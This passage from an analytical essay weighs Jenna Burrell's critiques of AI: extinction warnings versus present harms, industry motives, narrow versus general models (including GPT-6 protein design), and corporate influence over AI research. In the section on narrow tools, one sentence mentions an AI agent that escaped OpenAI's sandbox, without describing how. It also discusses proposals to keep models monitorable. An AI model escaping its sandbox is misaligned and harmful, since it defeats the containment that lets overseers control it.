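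Burrell's other example was Elon Musk's claim that self-driving cars would soon surpass and replace human drivers. She contrasted it with a Tesla whistleblower's files, which showed that safety problems were still widespread. This example looks much weaker than it did in 2023. Hubbard (2026) reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. The cars carried no passenger for nearly half of their miles. Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that the service had reached 14 cities by that month. Musk was wrong about the timing and about replacement, since most Americans still drive themselves, but it would also have been wrong to conclude that driverless cars would never arrive.

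Narayanan and his coauthor Sayash Kapoor have an explanation that fits both cases. They distinguish between AI methods, applications and adoption, and expect even transformative effects to unfold slowly, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A method can work years before hospitals, insurers and city governments change what they do, so forecasters who look only at the method will tend to predict change too early.

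The record of past predictions justifies distrust of confident dates, as Burrell says, but it is less useful for judging the risk of extinction. Hinton and Musk overestimated how quickly AI would take over useful jobs, which doesn't show that they overestimate how dangerous it could become. Skeptics also have a record, which includes Burrell's forecast about ChatGPT.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

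The claim about distraction is the easiest of the four to test, and two political scientists at the University of Zurich have tested part of it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

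Each participant read five news headlines with their opening lines, all about either catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed between groups in subject but not in tone. Depending on the experiment, participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

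The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, raising their rating of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction theory were right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen, but the rating of AI's capability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 in the first experiment. It also rose by 0.12 in the third, though that increase was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses.

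One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, this difference only just missed statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In every group of that experiment, people thought that immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe and that AI was more capable of causing them.

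Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) also give little reason to think that extinction is distracting the public from everything else. They conclude that messages about extinction have not mobilized people for long, and that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

These results count against Burrell if she meant that ordinary readers would stop caring about biased algorithms. But reading five headlines is much less exposure than years of coverage, and Burrell was also worried about "other priorities and conversations", which in practice means the time of legislators, journalists and funders. People can worry about both extinction and bias, but time spent discussing extinction can't be spent on problems such as biased hiring software. At one of Senator Chuck Schumer's forums on AI, Schumer apparently asked each guest to estimate the probability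 of doom, as Hendrix recalled in the 2024 podcast with Burrell.

The Zurich experiments did not test policymakers, so how the warnings affect official attention is still an open question. The European Union's AI Act is one piece of evidence against Burrell's view. The EU adopted it in 2024, a year after the statement, and it restricts several uses of AI in policing.

Later that June, the editors of *Nature* made much the same complaint as Burrell about the attention given to extinction, and *Big bang, low bar* (2024) is partly a reply to them. The worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Someone who wants extinction off the agenda therefore has to show that it's extremely improbable, and pointing to real harms elsewhere doesn't show this.

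### Who gains from the warning

Burrell found the timing of the statement suspicious. The EU was moving toward rules on copyright, privacy and policing, and Altman had recently suggested that the rules might force OpenAI out of Europe. He had taken that back within days, before the essay appeared, but a company may still find it easier to discuss a speculative danger than a law that would apply to it next year. Burrell added that executives who warn of AI's "superpowers" are also advertising them, and drawing attention away from the wealth and power they expect to gain.

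This explains Altman's signature better than it explains some of the others. Hinton had just left Google, and Yoshua Bengio was a professor in Montreal. Academics can have industry ties and reputations to protect, but neither man had an obvious reason to help OpenAI avoid European copyright rules.

An AI company's motive for warning of human extinction doesn't settle whether the warning is true. Vaccine makers gain when people fear a pandemic, and pandemics still happen. But the motive is a good reason to look for evidence from people who don't share it, and to be careful about letting the AI company write the rules.

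On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a proposal that tests the charge better than a signature could. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick, and want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

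A limit like this would bind OpenAI too, which counts against the view that the warnings are only a way to avoid restraint. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They also say the pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

But Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Until someone settles those details, the proposal places little burden on OpenAI. Shared limits would also stop rivals from overtaking OpenAI while it was being careful, which is a legitimate but self-interested reason to want them. In the same post, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI. Because the proposal is about superintelligence, it does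 not address the disputes over copyright, privacy and policing that Burrell accused the industry of avoiding. OpenAI's response when a legislature tries to turn the limits into law, with an inspector and a penalty, will be a better test of its motives.

### Tools built for one job

When asked in the podcast with Hendrix to respond to Silicon Valley's visions of the future, Burrell refused to offer a rival one. She wanted technology to have a "more humble" role, in which engineers find a problem in a particular field and apply AI to it. She said people have a much better chance of understanding and controlling a system that is only for diagnosing disease.

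Two and a half years later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) described general models that design proteins using only reasoning and code. Specialized tools had been the norm in this field. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins meant to attach to five targets. A partner company, Onava, made and tested 322 of them. Of these, 35 (10.9 percent) attached, including at least one for each target.

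That is below the 19 percent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a model built for protein design, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), although the two figures come from separate experiments. Specialized models also supplied the sequences of chemical building blocks for these designs and helped choose which to test. In a computer test of building proteins around a required structure, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7 percent of the time, RFdiffusion 27.8 percent, and GPT-6.2 slightly less than RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored 93 percent at predicting how small molecules fit into proteins, compared with 50 percent for the specialized DiffDock-L, according to the Japanese site oaoage in *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026). The general models were still weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, and attaching to a target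 is only an early step toward a safe drug.

General models can therefore match or beat specialized ones on some of these tasks, but not yet on all of them. Anyone who recommends narrow tools because they perform better will have to check that claim for each task, and the answer may change from year to year.

Burrell's reason was control, and the protein results don't refute it. RFdiffusion can produce a useless protein, or a harmful one if someone misuses it, but it can't write an email or break into a computer. A general model that designs proteins can also write and run programs and follow instructions on almost any subject, so people checking its safety have far more behavior to examine. The system that escaped from OpenAI's sandbox was an agent, and a program that only designed proteins would have had no way to escape.

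Her claim about understanding is less well supported. Her example of a system that even experts can't follow, in her 2016 article, was a network that only reads handwritten digits. General models at least produce text that people can read. For one of the five targets, the model first proposed how the new protein and its target might interact, then wrote code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that interaction. A biologist could follow the model's work by reading this plan, provided that the plan reflected what the model was actually doing.

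Burrell's example was diagnosing disease, and narrow tools have caused trouble in medical imaging, which is one part of that work. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, said in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that software for detecting abnormalities can slow doctors down because they have to work out which findings are false. Wu worries instead that trainees will trust the software too much. A single purpose makes these errors easier to count, since a hospital can compare the software's findings with what doctors later confirm, but it doesn't prevent the errors.

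Narayanan said in an interview quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025) that an AI system's power comes partly from its surroundings, which people control. A laboratory could give a general model one task, cut it off from the internet and test every protein before using it, which would achieve much of what Burrell wants. But the laboratory could later lift those restrictions, whereas RFdiffusion can only design proteins. A regulator may consider that built-in limit worth some loss of performance.

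## Corporate concentration and power over AI research

Whoever runs a general model decides which limits to put on it. Burrell wrote about the people with that kind of control before ChatGPT existed, in "The Society of Algorithms," which she and Marion Fourcade published in the *Annual Review of Sociology* in July 2021. The article is not Data & Society's work, since Burrell joined the institute a month later.

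### The coding elite

"The Society of Algorithms" surveys other scholars' research and makes its own argument. Burrell and Fourcade describe a new occupational class, the "coding elite", made up of software developers, technology executives, investors and computer science professors, who often move between these jobs. They have power because they control the code, data and machines that other people depend on. Below them is the "cybertariat", labor scholar Ursula Huws's term for people whose digital work earns little or nothing. They include content moderators, workers who label training data, and ordinary users whose posts and clicks become data.

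For example, every trip a ride-hailing driver makes produces a record of the route, the time it took and the passenger's rating. Engineers use those records to improve the program that sets fares and assigns trips. The driver can't inspect or change the program, but helps build it without being paid for that work.

A colleague of Burrell and Fourcade objects to this picture in *How is digitization changing work?*. The colleague accepts that software has changed nearly all work, even truck driving, where sensors now report drivers' performance to their bosses, but says journalists and social scientists are "too quick to jump" from there to the conclusion that coders rule everyone else.

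The objection has some merit. The people who use the trucking figures are managers, and most managers can't code. A junior programmer at a ride-hailing company earns far more than a driver but doesn't set the fares either, so a class that includes both programmers and investors is too broad to show who makes the decisions. Now that AI can write code, programming skill is a weaker source of power than it was in 2021, while owning the data and the computers matters just as much. Burrell's later work is less open to this criticism because it blames a much smaller group.

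### What computer science will publish

That work is the special issue of First Monday on AI and power, published on April 14, 2024. In *Introduction for the special issue*, Burrell and Metcalf (2024) argue that "the power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" constrain what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. If they are right, shaping what people say about AI is itself a form of power, and computer scientists can't name it in their own journals and conferences. Burrell and Metcalf think they have to name it, for the integrity of the field and for the people whose lives AI affects.

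Technology companies pay for research, employ many of the reviewers and hire many of the graduates, so even without censorship, a doctoral student might reasonably decide to write about something else. In the podcast with Hendrix, Burrell described a subtler pressure, in which people in the field use "optimism" to shut down conversation, as if any criticism were a demand to stop building technology, which none of the issue's contributors had made. Shazeda Ahmed, one of those contributors, added that American policymakers are wary of criticism because they associate technology with the country's dominance, and that companies encourage this.

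The issue began after a conference rejected a paper Burrell had submitted, though the reviews were useful. She knew of other papers about power in AI that were "floating around and not really finding a home", so she asked for them and found a journal willing to publish them together. The authors then reviewed one another's work. Metcalf asked them what earlier reviewers had said, and reported that many of the comments amounted to advice not to name power. Some reviewers had found a paper too negative about the research community or too sweeping about the people in it.

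The seven contributions include Burrell's paper on domination, a critique of the ideologies behind artificial general intelligence (AGI), a study of the AI safety community, and an argument against giving robots rights. In another, Metcalf and several coauthors ask how the public could take part in designing very large AI systems. Sociologists and social workers have good methods for learning what a particular neighborhood or group of families needs, but these methods work because they are local. Developers want a large language model to work for anyone, anywhere. Metcalf said the paper explores this tension without resolving it.

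### Whether the rejections prove the point

The reviews Metcalf described are evidence that some reviewers dislike criticism of their own field, but they don't show how common this is or that rich industrialists are the cause. Burrell looked for papers that had struggled to find a publisher, so she was bound to find rejected ones. The largest machine learning conferences turn down around three-quarters of their submissions, most of which have nothing to do with power. A reviewer who says a paper generalizes too much may also be right.

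Computing conferences have also published the kind of work that Burrell and Metcalf say is hard to publish. In 2022, FAccT, the conference on fairness and accountability, published "The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research" by Abeba Birhane and five coauthors. They analyzed the values expressed in 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of those large conferences, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report* (2022) describes. Only 15 percent of the papers linked their project to a need in society, and 1 percent discussed possible harm. Birhane and her coauthors also found increasingly close ties to technology companies. Later research on the subject includes *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025).

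Birhane argues in her thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), that even "technical" values such as accuracy are not politically neutral. For example, a face recognition program can be 99 percent accurate overall and still fail most of the time for a group that makes up 1 percent of the people tested. A researcher who reports only the overall figure treats that group as relatively unimportant, perhaps without noticing.

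Birhane's study supports Burrell and Metcalf in one respect, because it shows how rarely leading machine learning papers discuss harm. But it can't show whether reviewers rejected such discussion or authors never wrote it. Burrell and Metcalf could also reply that FAccT is friendlier to critics than NeurIPS, though Metcalf said that the pressure exists even in interdisciplinary computing venues, which would presumably include FAccT. In *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), which FAccT also published, some participants worried that researchers from big companies held key positions at the conference, and one said that some questions are difficult to ask within industrial research.

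Google made the best-known attempt to stop a critical paper. It fired Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, after she refused to retract work on the problems of large language models, according to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025). Google called her departure a resignation. FAccT published Gebru's paper in March 2021.

### How companies can shape research without rejecting it

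Funding may affect an AI paper's influence more than peer review does. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, 12 percent of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of papers with none.

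Public bodies and nonprofits funded about half the papers, five times as many as companies did, so those figures don't suggest that companies control the field through grants. But the count relies on acknowledgments, so it can miss papers by company employees, and it leaves out NeurIPS. Company-funded papers may have high citation rates because the companies have influence, or because projects with more computing power produced something useful.

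Bak-Coleman and his coauthors use the term "industrial selection" for the way funding can bias a field even when every scientist is honest. Suppose ten researchers study whether a product is harmful, and two sincerely doubt that it is. If the company funds only those two, they will publish more, win promotion and train more students. This can happen without any reviewer rejecting anyone, and an investigation of the two researchers would find no misconduct.

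Companies also control much of the data and can choose how to analyze it. In one study that found benefits to well-being, Meta's researchers used a looser test of statistical significance than usual. Joint studies of Facebook and the 2020 election used a stricter one, under which an apparent 2.6 percent fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform did not count as significant. It would have passed the looser test. The contrast shows how much the choice of method can matter, but it doesn't prove that anyone meant to mislead, because the stricter test is good practice when a study checks many outcomes.

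There is little evidence about other routes of influence. *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (2026) notes that most research on corporate sponsorship of academic conferences covers medicine and public health, and that hardly anyone has studied it across a whole discipline.

To test Burrell and Metcalf's claim properly, researchers would need every submission to several conferences over several years, with the reviews, scores, decisions and reviewers' ties to industry. They could then compare papers about corporate power with papers of similar quality on other topics. They could start with ICLR, another large machine learning conference, which already publishes its reviews, including those of many rejected papers.

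A still better approach would be an experiment in which organizers send reviewers two versions of the same paper, one that names companies and one that refers only to "developers", and compare the scores. It would need many papers, because peer review is inconsistent. In 2021 NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about 23 percent of them. Neither approach would detect papers that people decided not to write, so researchers would also have to survey people who had dropped the subject or left the field.

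### The TESCREAL thesis

The introduction blames ideology as well as wealth. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres give the issue's fullest account of that ideology, though Burrell does not necessarily agree with all of it. Gebru and Torres coined "TESCREAL" from the initials of seven overlapping movements. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings. Extropians and cosmists look forward to new kinds of minds spreading through space, and singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists try to reason better, effective altruists try to do the most good they can with their resources, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future.

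According to Jaiswal (2025), Gebru and Torres's *The TESCREAL Bundle* traces these movements back through transhumanism to early twentieth-century eugenics, and finds the same preoccupation with IQ and the same discriminatory attitudes in today's movement. On this basis, DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, says on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* that people building AGI use the language of safety and benefiting humanity "to evade accountability".

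Torres told Hendrix that the profit motive explains half or less of the race to build AGI. Google and Microsoft invested to make money, but in Torres's account DeepMind's founders started the company because they already believed that superintelligence would be the most important event in history. Torres thinks that without these ideologies almost nobody would be talking about AGI now.

The history of eugenics is the weakest part of the case against building AGI. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also helped invent correlation, and scientists still use correlation despite its origins. If people at AI companies hold racist views today, that is a reason to object to those views and to check the companies' products for bias, regardless of who influenced them.

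The claim about motives is more plausible, but it's hard to know what would have happened without the ideologies. One test is whether companies with no ties to these movements also want AGI. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, says it does. Its founders may have picked up the goal from Silicon Valley, but its example shows that the goal can now persist without the movement Torres describes.

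Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what it has to carry, but nobody can say in advance everything an AGI is for, so nobody can design a complete set of tests for it. Developers can still test a general model for particular uses and dangers. This is the best reason in the paper for preferring tools with a defined purpose, as Burrell does.

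### A reply to Gebru and Torres

The writer Ozy Brennan replied in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, published in *Asterisk*, a magazine with links to effective altruism. Brennan grants that the label helps outsiders notice assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because AI could kill everyone, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths, but both assume that AI will determine much of the future.

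Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle space. Brennan also denies that the movement does anything sinister, saying that it raises money, advises governments and courts journalists as other social movements do.

Torres fears that longtermists would sacrifice people alive today for trillions who might live later. Brennan answers that they mostly disagree about facts. If AI could cause extinction within 30 years, it deserves urgent attention even from someone who cares only about people already born. Caring about the distant future might also lead someone to take climate change more seriously. Large effective altruist funders divide their money between present and future people.

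Brennan is right that people can share a vocabulary without sharing beliefs. Gebru and Torres accept part of this, since they say that many people who work on AGI don't hold these views, and Torres has friends at DeepMind who reject them. But in the essay, Brennan deals mainly with Torres's other writing, says almost nothing about eugenics, and doesn't answer the argument about testing. The essay therefore weakens the claim that there is a single movement more than it weakens the case against AGI.

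### The study of the AI safety community

Ahmed and several coauthors wrote less polemically about some of the same people in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. The paper describes an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and looks at four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might join a campus reading group, find the forums, take a job at an AI company and later read safety research by people from the same circles.

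Ahmed told Hendrix that the project began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to the field. Some computer science professors took grants that freed them from teaching for a semester, without asking what the donor believed. Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt that November and its grant fund dissolved, but the community kept growing. Ahmed wants its members to disclose their funding, as scientists who take tobacco money are expected to. Ahmed also said that some members had advised each other online not to mention links to effective altruism.

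It is reasonable to ask for disclosure. But most academic fields have prizes, career networks and members who cite their friends, and none of this makes their findings false. It does make mistaken assumptions less likely to be challenged. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly suggests that researchers worried about extinction lost some of academia's strengths when they built their own institutions. Contributors to First Monday took a similar risk by reviewing one another's papers.

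### Who should make the rules

Burrell advised policymakers to include people with a wider range of expertise, income and life experience in decisions about computing. She told Hendrix that legislators see computing as extraordinarily complicated and hand the decisions to the people who build it. Burrell, who has a computer science degree, thought this "very dangerous", partly because complexity gives technologists an excuse to say that everyone else must trust them.

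This is good advice about decisions such as how much danger to accept for the sake of cheaper medicines, which is a question for the public. It could be bad advice about evidence, because a legislator who wants to know whether a safety test can detect a dangerous ability needs someone who understands the test. Governments that employ too few technical people will also depend more on the companies' experts, which is the outcome Burrell wants to avoid. Metcalf advised funding sociotechnical research, which would help with this if the money came from outside the industry.

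In the interview, Burrell proposed consultation, human review, and rules about what software may decide, and she compared AI to cars, which governments license and regulate. She did not propose antitrust action or any other market remedy, such as breaking up the largest companies, limiting their investments in AI developers or building public computing centers. This omission is odd in an argument about the wealth of a few industrialists, because rules like hers could restrain a company and still let it fund the research, employ the reviewers and own the computers.

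### Cheap models and expensive computers

How much the gap matters depends on whether a few companies will keep controlling AI. Gnewuch and Ruas write that data, computing power and skilled people give the largest firms an advantage. Two announcements in January 2025 gave evidence for opposite answers. DeepSeek released R1, a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) anyone could download. R1 came close to OpenAI's best public model on several math and coding tests and cost far less to use. The next day, OpenAI and its partners said they planned to invest up to $500 billion in American data centers over four years.

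Open-weight models weaken the argument about concentration in some ways. A university can run one on its own machines, study its inner workings and publish what it finds without a company's permission. A small business can switch suppliers. But training the next model still takes money, and the company that pays for it decides whether to release it. Downloading a model also doesn't give researchers the records of how millions of people use a company's products, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues consider essential for studying harm.

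Cheap models also don't necessarily help the people subject to automated decisions. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* argues that automated systems in banking, hiring and criminal justice concentrate power among the organizations that deploy them. If a benefits agency replaced an expensive commercial system with a free model, it would depend less on its supplier, but its claimants would depend on the agency as much as before. Competition among AI developers could therefore solve much of the problem described in the First Monday introduction without solving the one in Burrell's domination paper.

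### From journals to government

Data & Society returned to the subject in June 2025 with "Ideologies of Control", a series of essays published with Tech Policy Press. Metcalf and Meg Young introduced the series, and Burrell is not among the listed contributors. Like the earlier issue, the series examined ideology, but it turned from academic publishing to the second Trump administration. Both organizations receive grants from the MacArthur Foundation, according to the foundation's *Diagnosing the Problems with AI in Governance*.

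In *Tech Power and the Crisis of Democracy*, Metcalf and Young (2025) argue that technology billionaires were using the promise of AI to justify dismantling public institutions. In their view, an official could announce that a chatbot would replace dismissed civil servants and use that as a pretext for the cuts, even if the chatbot failed. Other contributors wrote about military contracts, energy, gig work and cuts to public services. Ben Green, the critic of human oversight policies, wrote about why reforming government with AI is harder than it looks.

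Metcalf and Young asked the contributors to "name and dispel" myths, so the essays were meant to argue a case, not to test it neutrally. Some of the evidence in the introduction is thin, such as the suggestion by unnamed commentators that a chatbot had drafted the administration's tariffs. The argument about power is stronger than the doubts about what AI can do. A government can use a broken system as an excuse, but a system that works well would let the government replace far more civil servants and would give the system's supplier more influence over the state.
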